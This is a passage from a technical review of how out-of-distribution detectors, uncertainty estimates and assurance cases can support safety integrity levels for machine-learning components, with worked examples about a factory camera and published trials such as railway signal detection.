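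Other detectors measure distances between the network's internal features, as DDU does. For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer runs the training images through the network and calculates the mean features μ_k of each class and their shared spread Σ. The distance of a new image with features f(x) is

d(x) = min_k √[(f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)]

and the software rejects the image if d is too large. The matrix Σ⁻¹ expresses each deviation relative to the normal variation. If a feature typically varies by 0.1 among training images, a deviation of 0.5 counts as five, but if it varies by 1, the same deviation counts as a half. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the most similar training images instead of the distance to a class mean.

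### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

SafeML judges a whole window of recent inputs rather than a single image. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* divides the method into a design phase and a run-time phase. At design time, the developer stores the distribution of each feature as a function F(v), the share of training images whose feature value is at most v. At run time, the software collects n recent inputs, calculates the same function F_n for them and measures how far apart the two functions are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, for example, is the largest gap between them:

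D = max_v |F_n(v) − F(v)|

If 40 per cent of the training images have a brightness below 100, but 90 per cent of the last 50 images do, the distance D between the two brightness distributions is at least 0.5. The software averages the distances over all features and, if the average exceeds a threshold, can disregard the network's output or call an operator.

A window of 50 images is poorly suited to detecting one unusual person. A single image can change F_n by at most 0.02, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 50 images at 90 per cent confidence detects a difference only when the gap is about 0.17 or more. Filling the window also takes five seconds at ten images a second, in which time somebody can walk about eight metres. SafeML is therefore better suited to detecting fog or a move to another factory than to detecting a hooded coat. With a fixed camera, 50 successive pictures of the same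 empty floor also vary far less than the training images, which could trigger a false alarm.

*Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that SafeML originally came without a threshold or a systematic way to choose one. The paper proposes using statistical power analysis to decide how many inputs the window needs. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge. It also lists SafeML among the few techniques that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites for uncertainty in machine learning, although a citation doesn't show that a technique is adequate for any SIL.

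### The traffic-sign study

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replaced SafeML's yes-or-no answer with a number from 0 to 1, which an uncertainty wrapper could use as its scope estimate. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a 12-layer network on clean pictures of German traffic signs. It read 99.6 per cent of the validation images correctly.
2. They added artificial fog, frost or both to test images, and accuracy on the corrupted test set fell to about 64 per cent.
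3. They sorted images into batches of 50 with a steadily rising share of misread signs.
4. They measured each batch's distance from the training data and fitted a curve that converts distance into an expected error rate.
5. They applied the curve to batches of new images and rejected any batch whose estimate exceeded a limit.

Distances between raw pixels separated the batches poorly, so Farhad and colleagues used 100 values from the network's last layer, condensed to 11. SafeML doesn't need access to the network in principle, but this version uses the network's features, so it can miss the same differences between inputs that the network misses.

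The table gives the results for a limit of 0.4, with the same types of corruption as in calibration. A batch counted as bad if the network misclassified more than 40 per cent of its inputs. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Distance measure | Batches rejected | Of these, wrongly | Bad batches accepted | Share of bad batches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 139 | 16 | 15 | 11% |
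| Anderson–Darling | 133 | 19 | 21 | 16% |
| Epps–Singleton | 154 | 35 | 23 | 16% |
| Cramér–von Mises | 125 | 16 | 23 | 17% |
| Wasserstein | 129 | 20 | 27 | 20% |
| DTS | 137 | 27 | 29 | 21% |

The shares are approximate, because the total number of bad batches should be the same in every row but works out at between 132 and 142. The new method still did much better than fixed thresholds. With thresholds from an earlier study, the Cramér–von Mises version accepted all 104 bad batches, while the Wasserstein version caught every bad batch but rejected 353 acceptable ones. With recalculated thresholds, every version tested accepted at least 100 bad batches.

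The study's 11 per cent is a share of batches, and an acceptable batch can still contain up to 20 misread signs, so the figure cannot be used as m, the share of dangerous errors that a monitor accepts. Suppose 100 bad batches contain 25 errors each and 400 good ones contain five each. A detector that accepts 11 per cent of the bad batches and all the good ones lets through 275 + 2,000 = 2,275 of the 4,500 errors, so m is about 0.51.

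Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* applied the method to larger and smaller changes in the input. The estimate was between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of traffic signs, and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers. For a person detector trained on everyday photographs, it stayed below 0.16 on similar photographs and was between 0.43 and 0.47 on street scenes from another collection. The estimates clearly separate the two sets of photographs, but a limit of 0.5 would have accepted every batch of street scenes. Fraunhofer IESE doesn't report how well the detector found people in those scenes, so it is unclear whether accepting them would have been a mistake.

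### What a benchmark score means for safety

Most benchmarks report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against wrong ones. *OpenOOD* (2022) explains it as the probability that a familiar input gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Safety engineers can misread the name of a related measure, the false-positive rate at 95 per cent. *OpenOOD* treats familiar inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is the dangerous mistake of accepting an unfamiliar input.

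In their 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested whether each method's epistemic uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar pictures. They used two "near" sets of objects that resemble ImageNet's classes and two "far" sets, iNaturalist and Textures, which show wildlife and surface patterns. On the far sets, the deep ensemble was clearly better at this task than the ordinary network.

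On the same far sets, the combination of detectors in *SABRE* (2026) scored 98.3 on iNaturalist and 98.9 on Textures. These are apparently AUROC values in per cent, and the best single detectors came within a point of them. If familiar and unfamiliar images had bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 98.3 would put the centres three standard deviations apart. The threshold would then determine how many unfamiliar images the system misses and how many familiar ones it wrongly flags.

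| Familiar images accepted | False alarms at ten images a second | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | One every 2 seconds | 9% |
| 99% | One every 10 seconds | 25% |
| 99.9% | One every 100 seconds | 54% |

Even at the setting in the last row, a machine that stopped at every alarm would stop 36 times an hour, and the detector would still accept more than half of the unfamiliar images. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so a developer needs rates measured at the chosen threshold.

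A detector that scores well on one kind of image may not score well on another. In *SABRE*'s tests on pictures of tissue, detectors based on confidence did worse than guessing because they rated ordinary tissue as stranger than outliers. The Mahalanobis distance still worked. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed in 7 of 13 settings, and that the Mahalanobis distance did worse on a collection as broad as ImageNet. It also found that the traditional benchmark is not visually clean, which makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. A developer therefore can't choose a detector from a published ranking alone.

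### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A detector can be excellent at finding unfamiliar inputs and still miss most of a network's mistakes, because the network may make them on familiar inputs, such as a grey shape at dusk. The detector can also cause a needless stop if it rejects an image in which the network has correctly detected a wheelchair user, despite having seen none in training.

Let s be the share of dangerous errors that happen on unfamiliar inputs, b the share of those errors that the detector accepts, and r the share of familiar inputs that it rejects. If the detector is no more likely to reject a familiar input when the network is wrong about it, then

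m = s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

With s = 0.5, b = 0.09 and r = 0.05, m is 0.52. A perfect detector, with b = 0, would reduce it only to 0.475. The busy machine in the earlier calculation of e × m needed an m of 0.0001, which even a perfect detector could reach only if about 99.99 per cent of the dangerous errors happened on unfamiliar inputs. Confidence scores can do better than the formula suggests, since they also tend to be low for ambiguous familiar images.

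The share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts in a benchmark isn't exactly b either, because it includes images that the network classifies correctly. Misclassified images may be harder to detect than those, because when the network mistakes a person for background, its internal features may also resemble those it produces for background.

In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the ordinary network was much more competitive at rejecting its own errors than at recognising unfamiliar images, which supports treating the two tasks separately.

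### How accuracy falls as inputs change

A threshold between familiar and unfamiliar inputs would be easiest to choose if accuracy dropped sharply at some point as inputs became less familiar. In 2020, Lohn tested whether this happens by altering 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, each at ten strengths, and giving them to five networks that he had not adapted to the alterations. The alterations included blur, noise, darkening, brightening, and covering part of the picture with one large patch or many small ones.

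Accuracy mostly fell gradually, but the shape of the decline depended on the alteration. With Gaussian blur, it fell roughly in a straight line, then levelled off well above random guessing. Many small patches, which resemble snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. The networks had different weaknesses. Inception and Xception were both comparatively stable against noise, but Inception did poorly when the pictures became brighter or darker, while Xception behaved more like a network of a different design. Tolerance to darkness therefore has to be tested separately for each network.

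Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. It got 3.1 per cent of words wrong in one set of clearly read sentences, 22.9 per cent with Indian accents and 21.6 per cent in real background noise. Human listeners got 5.0, 22.2 and 11.8 per cent wrong.

All of these systems are long out of date, and newer ones may tolerate larger changes. If accuracy still declines gradually, any threshold is a compromise, because the network will make more errors than usual on inputs just inside it and will still be right about many just outside it. Lohn suggests grading inputs from "in-distribution" to "very far" and setting an acceptable failure rate for each grade, based on how often such inputs occur. This requires measuring the network's accuracy at each grade, because detecting that an input differs from the training data reveals little about how the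 network will handle it.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn this task from familiar data alone. Suppose a share α of future inputs is unfamiliar. The risk to minimise is

R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out

where R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs, including false alarms, and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the lowest possible risk as the training data grow. It has to do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a stated set of possibilities.

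Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable if that set contains every possibility. The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the same grey shape could be a familiar coat stand or an unfamiliar kind of person, the best decision depends on how common each is, and the training data don't contain that information. Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable, because many different boundaries can fit the same training images.

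For fully connected networks, and for detectors that apply a softmax or energy threshold to them, detection when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, so the result offers no practical reassurance. The more useful case is a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, where detection is learnable under suitable conditions and a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed. Detection may be impossible when unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones, and a full theory is still missing. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to the AUROC and again concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

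In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the earlier results too pessimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the unknown distribution. Detection then becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if the two groups don't overlap and at least one has a sufficiently smooth distribution. When there is a gap, a detector can work by accepting only inputs that lie within the gap distance of a training example. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow.

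The relaxed definition is less helpful to an assessor because the developer can't calculate in advance how much data will be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a fixed amount is enough if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, but that amount could be enormous. Placing one training image in every cell of a grid with ten steps along each of 11 features would take 100 billion images. Someone would also have to know the size of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which may be very small, as between a worker in an old coat and one in a new coat.

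### Unfamiliar inputs that nobody tested

Developers can test a detector only on unfamiliar inputs they already have. If it catches all 2,995 pictures of fog, the formula for a test without failures supports a miss rate below 0.001 for similar fog, but not for steam, glare or a new uniform.

Farhad and colleagues tried other corruptions with a limit of 0.5. On fog and frost, which they had used for calibration, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected 11 batches, all correctly, and accepted one bad batch. With snow instead of fog, it rejected 14, half of them wrongly, and accepted three bad ones. With two kinds of blur, it rejected 13, five of them wrongly, and accepted no bad ones. Too few bad batches were accepted to compare those counts, but the wrong rejections suggest that the fitted curve did not transfer well to new corruptions.

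A fairer test would leave out one kind of change at a time, tune the detector on the others and check whether it catches the missing one. Each kind of change, not each image, then counts as one independent case. A detector that caught all of ten kinds could still miss up to 26 per cent of new kinds, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing at the same confidence that it misses less than 1 per cent would take 299 kinds without a failure. These figures assume that the tested kinds are a random sample of future ones, but developers choose the changes they can think of.

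### Declared operating domains

The best reply to this objection is to reduce what the detector has to catch. Developers can declare an operating domain, which is a list of the conditions that their test data cover, and stop the system whenever it leaves them. Lohn gives the example of restricting self-driving cars to sunny, dry regions. For the camera beside the machine, the list might look like this:

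| Condition | Conventional check |
|---|---|
| Enough light | Light sensor beside the machine |
| No fog or steam | Light beam across the area, with a receiver that measures its strength |
| Clean lens, camera in its original position | Printed pattern on the floor that simple software must find in each image |
| Only staff in tested workwear | Locked gate and a site rule |

These checks don't use the network's weights, and engineers can calculate the sensors' hardware failure rates in the usual way. Suppose the light is too low 1 per cent of the time and the sensor fails to report this one time in 1,000. The camera then operates in undetected low light only 0.001 per cent of the time, provided that low light doesn't make the sensor more likely to fail.

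The domain also needs an expiry date. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) uses the example of a car that recognises German stop signs. The car might cross into France, or Germany might introduce a new sign design. The paper estimates the probability of use outside the domain from the fleet's recorded locations and images and from how often signs have changed in the past. The estimate increases over time. If the failure bound inside the domain is 0.001 and the overall limit is 0.003, the developers have to collect new evidence before the probability of being outside reaches about 0.002.

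Sensors and rules can cover only the conditions on the list. The gate rule is also weakest for the people most at risk, such as a visitor in an untested type of coat who follows an employee through the gate. A learned detector still has to catch such cases, but a narrow domain may make this easier. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* found that the Mahalanobis distance works better when familiar images form compact groups, as pictures of one factory floor from one fixed camera probably do. A single detector sold to hundreds of different factories would lose that advantage.

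## What rules have been proposed for matching evidence to integrity levels?

Researchers have proposed three main ways of deciding how much evidence a learned component needs at a given level. The first reserves part of the level's failure limit for the component's errors. The second sets development measures for each level, as IEC 61508 does for conventional software. The third asks the developer to write an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for its claims, and defend it before an assessor. None of them has official force for a SIL. The first depends on assumptions about very rare errors, nobody knows how effective the measures in the second are for machine learning, and assessors have no agreed standard for accepting an assurance case.

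### A share of the failure limit

A learned model gives some wrong answers even when its developers have made no mistake, so Braband and Schäbe count these answers as random dangerous failures. In their approach, the assessor analyses the model, reserves part of the integrity level's failure limit for the model's errors, and then assesses the system like any other that contains a complicated mathematical model.

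Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L. Those of right objects follow another bell curve, further up the scale. The system answers "right" if the measurement exceeds a threshold z. If the dangerous error is to call a left object "right", its probability is

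α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Nobody knows m_L and σ_L exactly, so the developer estimates them from a sample and uses a pessimistic limit for each. Each limit has a probability γ of being wrong. Braband and Schäbe count this toward the allowed PFD too, so the model's share is α + 2γ. SIL 1 allows a PFD of up to 0.1. They allocate 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the model, and set α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125 for the model.

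They leave the rest of the calculation to the reader. With a sample of 100 left objects, the threshold has to lie about 2.6 sample standard deviations above the sample mean. If the developer knew both parameters exactly, 1.96 would be enough. At SIL 4, where the PFD limit is 0.0001, the same split moves the threshold to about 6.1 standard deviations. The system then calls many right objects "left", unless the two groups lie far apart. (The paper's formula for m_L subtracts the margin of error, although its text asks for an upper limit. These figures add it.)

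This accounting is stricter than a test at a fixed 95 per cent confidence, because the allowed probability of a misleading test result shrinks with the failure limit. For example, if a developer gives half of the upper PFD limit of SIL 2 to hardware and splits the rest evenly between α and a single γ, a test without failures takes 2,394 demands instead of the 299 needed at 95 per cent confidence.

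The calculation depends on the assumed bell curve being correct, and 100 measurements contain no information about what happens six standard deviations from the mean. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason. They illustrate the danger with four well-known data sets that have the same summary statistics to at least two decimal places. A straight line suits the first, but the second is curved, the third contains an outlier, and a single point determines the slope of the fourth.

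Checking the model is therefore the main part of their assessment. The developer has to disclose the model, and the assessor compares it with scientific theory or with accepted models, such as those for a train's braking curve. For neural networks, they cite theorems showing that a single layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function. These theorems give little assurance about the camera, because they show that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite set of pictures will find them.

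Braband and Schäbe pose a simple-sounding challenge, which they don't claim to have solved. Given points in a plane that belong to two classes, the sole task is to choose any classifier and state checkable assumptions under which it meets a SIL. If nobody can do that, they argue, at least some classes of AI algorithms can't be used in safety functions.

### Performance classes borrowed from sensors

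The Japanese SEAMS project, which studies machine learning in cars, takes its number from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people from machinery. Morikawa and Matsubara apply the specification's formula to a learned component:

P > 1 − L / D

Here P is the probability that the output stays within a safe range, L is the upper PFH limit of the required level, and D is the number of demands per hour. The specification also defines performance classes A to F. SIL 3 corresponds to class E, which requires P to exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

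The class E limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per demand matches the SIL 3 upper limit of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour only at four demands an hour. At the busy machine, with ten approaches an hour, a component that only just met class E would fail 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. A developer should therefore use the formula with the site's own demand rate instead of the class figure, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ per demand here.

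Morikawa and Matsubara consider a network that measures distance and whose outputs follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, the safe range has to extend about 56 cm either side of the true distance for the output to stay within it with the class E probability. If the blade must stop when somebody is 2 metres away, the controller would have to stop it at a measured 2.56 metres. This margin is practical, and a few hundred measurements would be enough to estimate the standard deviation.

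The result changes greatly if the errors don't quite follow a bell curve. Suppose one approach in 1,000 happens in glare, where the standard deviation is 50 cm instead of 10 cm. The overall standard deviation rises only to 10.1 cm, which a developer would hardly notice. But about a quarter of the measurements in glare fall outside the safe range, which amounts to 0.00026 of all approaches, or about 10,000 times the class E limit.

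Checking directly that the errors follow a bell curve isn't practical. A thousand test approaches show the curve's shape only out to about three standard deviations, but the claim depends on errors beyond five and a half. Confirming the class E probability without assuming any curve would take about 120 million approaches. A sensor maker may have physical reasons to expect a bell curve, but a network can mistakenly measure the distance to a poster behind the worker, and that error can be any size. Morikawa and Matsubara assume the curve without offering a test of it, so the method is hard to defend at SIL 3. The method also needs an output with a safe range, such as a distance, so it doesn't work for a label such as "clear".

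They treat the number as evidence only that the output is reliable. For evidence that the process is reliable, they adapt Automotive SPICE, which carmakers use to assess software development. For instance, the developer would record the number of layers, the optimiser and the type of training data as the component's architectural design. They also consider whether four tools for explaining AI models could support activities such as specifying requirements and white-box testing. None fully supports any of the activities.

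In a comparison of five approaches by effort, the sensor formula and a record of past use had the lowest and best scores, with 5 points each. A separate monitor scored 7 and redundant networks 11. These scores are rough judgements of cost and difficulty, so a low score doesn't mean an approach makes the system safer.

### Levels and tables made for AI

A table listing the measures for each level would be the easiest rule for a developer to follow. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) discusses levels specifically for AI, and *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out a comparable scheme for certification. The certification scheme has four criticality levels, based on the worst consequence if the application fails. Each point in an audit catalogue belongs to a level, and an application must fulfil all the points at its own level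 and below.

The consequences include injury, breaches of privacy and harm to the environment, and the highest-rated one determines the level. A camera that films staff all day might therefore get its level from the privacy consequences. Such a level couldn't replace a SIL, which depends only on the safety function.

*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) uses a type of neural network to indicate the SIL that a system can achieve, with an explanation. Developers enter how far their system meets a list of requirements. This could help a team find gaps early, but it seems weak as evidence for an assessor because the result depends on the developers' own ratings and on another learned model that would itself need assessment.

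*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) makes the most direct criticism of such tables. It considers how a committee might add AI to the SIL tables. At each level, measures for AI should be as effective as the existing measures for ordinary software, but the standards don't define how effective the existing measures are. To recommend deep ensembles at SIL 2, for example, a committee would have to compare them with branch testing, and nobody has measured how much risk branch testing removes.

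Their other objection is that learned models don't reach the targets. SIL 4 allows a PFD between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, while models for common classification tasks misclassify between one input in ten and one in 1,000. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly compares a typical accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent with the hazard rates of the railway SILs. Accuracy gives errors per decision and hazard rates give failures per hour, but the models still fall short when the units are converted.

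This objection is convincing for high levels and for machines that call on the safety function often. When demands are rare, though, error rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ fall within the PFD bands of SIL 1 and SIL 2. If a model's rate of dangerous misses were as low as its overall error rate, the targets alone wouldn't rule out a table for those two levels. The lack of a suitable measure would still be a problem at every level.

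The idea has recently spread to general-purpose AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that an equivalent of SILs could clarify the safety cases of developers of the most capable models. It compares SILs with the levels these developers already set, which mostly grade how dangerous a model's abilities are rather than how dependably a protective function works. It also mentions long-standing reservations about SILs and says that many quantitative methods are likely to be difficult to apply in this field.

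### Requirements for the uncertainty estimate

None of these rules specifies how good an uncertainty estimate has to be. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, derive this from the intended use, in five steps:

1. Collect the high-level requirements and define the conditions in which the estimate has to work.
2. Turn the requirements into measurable acceptance criteria.
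3. Choose an estimation method whose known properties fit the criteria.
4. Decide how deeply to test each criterion.
5. Run the tests and decide whether the estimate passes.

The conditions in the first step must usually be wider than those for the network itself. A network trained for clear air doesn't have to find people in fog, but its uncertainty estimate should still be reliable in fog, because the monitor relies on that estimate to reject the network's output.

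Each quantitative criterion in the second step consists of a description of the data, a measure and a threshold. For the camera, the criteria might include these:

| Data | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches by people at dusk | Share of the network's misses that the monitor accepts (m) | Below 0.05 |
| Approaches by people in fog | The same | Below 0.05 |
| Images of the empty floor | Share that the monitor rejects | Below 0.00001 |

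At ten images a second, the last criterion allows about one false alarm every three hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that each of the first two criteria is met requires at least 59 misses per criterion, all rejected.

The choice of measure affects which estimates pass. A common measure for numerical outputs is the negative log-likelihood, which for an error e and a stated standard deviation σ is log σ + e²/(2σ²), apart from a constant. If the network is off by 40 cm, stating a deviation of 10 cm instead of 40 cm adds 6.1 to the score, while stating 160 cm adds only 0.9. The measure therefore penalises overconfidence more than excess caution, which suits a safety function. The expected calibration error penalises both mistakes roughly equally. Sicking and colleagues warn that the standard versions of most such measures assume normally distributed errors, and ask developers to test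 this assumption for their own system.

A team could use a SIL to set the thresholds in this procedure. Sicking and colleagues describe deriving a threshold for one network from a system-level requirement, such as a maximum collision rate, and call this process inevitably qualitative. Their procedure also lets a team change the test cases or the testing strategy after a failed test. That may be reasonable if the test was faulty, but an assessor would want to see every failed test and the reason for each change.

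### Assurance cases instead of tables

Adler and Klaes propose replacing the tables with assurance cases, for reasons that aren't specific to machine learning. Existing standards were written for fairly simple safety functions, such as an emergency stop. A mobile robot that swerves around people instead of stopping has to predict where everyone nearby will go, and each prediction depends on assumptions about the surroundings. A checklist can require developers to look for such assumptions, but it doesn't show whether they found them all.

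An assurance case makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose a supplier claims that an infrared camera reports correctly whether a worker is in an area. The claim depends on the camera being able to detect the worker's body heat through any clothing. No other component can guarantee this, so the assumption becomes a restriction on workers' clothing that the site operator has to enforce.

Adler and Klaes outline an argument for learned models that starts before any testing. The developer first shows that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then that the design limits the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable. The developer must then support two claims about the model: that the probability of its critical failures has been reduced as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability meets a target. The second claim again requires a numerical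 target like the one a SIL sets. Supporting it takes just as much testing, although an assurance case can explain why the tests are relevant.

They also want developers to attach indicators to claims and assumptions and measure those indicators after installation. If the case assumes that people in untested clothing appear less than once a month, staff can count how often this happens. This could reveal situations that nobody had considered. Such monitoring works better for assumptions about the site than for the miss rate, because most misses go unrecorded.

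Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal in a workshop with industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, and reported several difficulties. Suppliers don't want to disclose their designs to the companies that would have to check the argument. Few people know both safety engineering and data science. A checklist can be faster and cheaper than such an argument. The most serious difficulty is that two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case, since existing guidance covers how to assess a case but not when to accept it.

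### Uncertainty about the argument itself

If an auditor has to judge an argument, it helps to know where it might be wrong. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), analyse this by comparing two failure rates:

actual rate = Σ_i P(i) × F(i)

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ_j F(j)

F is 1 if the model violates its safety requirement on an input and 0 if it doesn't. The actual rate weights each possible input i by P(i), how often it occurs in service, while the estimate weights all n test cases j equally.

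Suppose half of the test approaches took place in daylight, with a miss rate of 0.0001, and half at dusk, with a miss rate of 0.002. The estimated rate is 0.00105. The actual rate is 0.00029 at a site where a tenth of the approaches happen at dusk, and 0.0018 at a site where nine tenths do. If the two site rates are read as PFDs, the first is in the SIL 3 band and the second is in the SIL 2 band, although the network and the test are the same.

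Burton and Herd sort the reasons for such gaps into four levels, taken from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples here apply these levels to a summer test in which the camera had no misses in 2,995 approaches.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether the next person wears a dark coat |
| 2 | Conclusions from limited data | The test rules out a miss rate above 0.001 with only 95 per cent confidence |
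| 3 | Completeness of the evidence | The test contains no winter clothing |
| 4 | Knowledge of how things work | Nobody knows which features make the network overlook a person |

More test cases reduce uncertainty at level 2, but they don't help at level 3 if they come from the same summer. Burton and Herd expect to rely largely on qualitative judgement at level 4, and they consider confidence in an argument high only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels. By that standard, the numerical rules of Braband and Schäbe and of SEAMS cover the first two levels well and leave the other two to the check of the model and its data.

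Several researchers have tried to calculate overall confidence in an assurance case from values assigned to its parts. Burton and Herd point out that those values are subjective. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found no plausible justification for basing decisions about critical systems on any of these techniques.

### Where the proposals conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a model's errors are random or systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that software failures are systematic, and that measuring them as random failures is technically infeasible and hides the design problems behind them. The camera's failure to see hooded coats is an example of a systematic failure.

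Braband and Schäbe can reply that the inputs are random even if the network isn't. For example, people in hooded coats arrive by chance, and the network misses them every time. A failure probability is therefore meaningful, but it applies to the network and its site together. A share of the failure budget makes sense for a declared operating domain with a known mix of approaches, but much less for a figure on a data sheet.

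The proposals disagree less than it seems over whether a number can replace a prescribed process. Braband and Schäbe still want to check the model, and Morikawa and Matsubara want a documented process. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that when a system needs very high confidence, somebody has to thoroughly understand its internal design and operation, so a number from testing isn't enough. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, puts more weight on process. It combines existing standards with ISO/PAS 8800 in a single lifecycle, illustrated with an AI-based motor controller.

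The proposals differ most in who decides whether the evidence is enough. With a table, a committee decides in advance for everyone. With a failure budget, the assessor mainly has to decide whether the statistical model is right, and with an assurance case, the assessor has to judge the whole argument. As a compromise, Adler and Klaes suggest that regulation fix the top claims of the argument and let developers choose how to support them. Auditors would then judge the same claims, though they could still disagree about the evidence.

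A developer who can't satisfy any of these rules can try to lower what the system requires of the model. Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid an extensive assessment of the AI. Either its failures have no critical consequences, or a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL checks every dangerous decision and blocks it when needed. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* takes the first approach. Its design process starts by classifying the AI's usage level rather than assigning it a SIL. An input guard then checks the format and range of the data, a voting component combines the AI outputs, and an independent monitor informs an operator who can override the outputs. Faults in the guard or the monitor don't affect the safety function.

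For cars, Lohn mentions reducing exposure to the hazard or giving a human the opportunity to intervene. An ASIL D hazard becomes ASIL B if limiting the car's driving conditions lowers the exposure rating by one step and the driver's ability to intervene lowers the controllability rating by one step. The developer then needs less evidence about the network, but must show that the car stays within those conditions and that the driver reacts in time.

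## What have safety cases and trials in real applications shown?

Published trials give little support for relying on an uncertainty estimate at any integrity level. Of the five applications in the table, only an experimental braking system needs such an estimate to meet a safety requirement, and it runs only in a simulator. The others rely on conventional equipment for protection, add run-time checks around the learned component, or make no safety claim. None of the applications links its measured results to a specific SIL or ASIL, and the developers or their project partners did all the testing.

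| Application | Check on the learned component | If the check fails | What carries the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating railway signals | Conformal margins | Not specified | No claim made |
| Braking for pedestrians | How well a second network can reproduce the image | The car doesn't brake, and the driver has to | The detector and the check together |
| Forecasting a hydrogen leak | Ensemble spread and prediction intervals | Operators act cautiously | A conventional shutdown system |
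| Estimating a battery's charge | Monitor without AI | The monitor blocks the estimate | Mainly the monitor |
| Planning a robot's movements | Several run-time checks | The checks intervene | The checks around the planner |

### Locating railway signals

Train drivers on secondary lines in France still watch for light signals beside the track. A system to assist them would locate each signal in a camera image, check the location and then read the signal. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) addresses the first step. Some of the researchers work for SNCF, the French national railway company.

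A detector draws a box around each signal it finds. The conformal step adds a margin, calculated from labelled images, so the box is likely to contain the whole signal. Andéol and colleagues set the permitted error rate at 10 per cent and tried two kinds of guarantee.

The first guarantee covers only signals that the detector has found. If the detector finds 60 per cent of signals and the enlarged boxes fully contain 90 per cent of those, the system has fully enclosed only 54 per cent of all signals. Under the second guarantee, which covers every signal in the image, on average no more than 10 per cent may lie partly or wholly outside the boxes. The table gives the average factor by which the sides of a box had to grow to meet each guarantee. Average precision summarises how well the detector worked before the conformal step, with 1 as the best score.

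| Detector | Average precision | Growth, detected signals only | Growth, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.23 | 1.35 | No margin is enough |
| DETR | 0.29 | 1.81 | No margin is enough |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on railway images | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained on railway images | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 |

YOLOv5m looks best under the first guarantee because it draws few boxes and places them accurately. The original version cannot meet the second guarantee because in too many images it draws no box to enlarge. After retraining, its boxes have to grow thirteenfold in both width and height, so a box of 20 by 40 pixels becomes about 260 by 520 in an image of 1,280 by 720.

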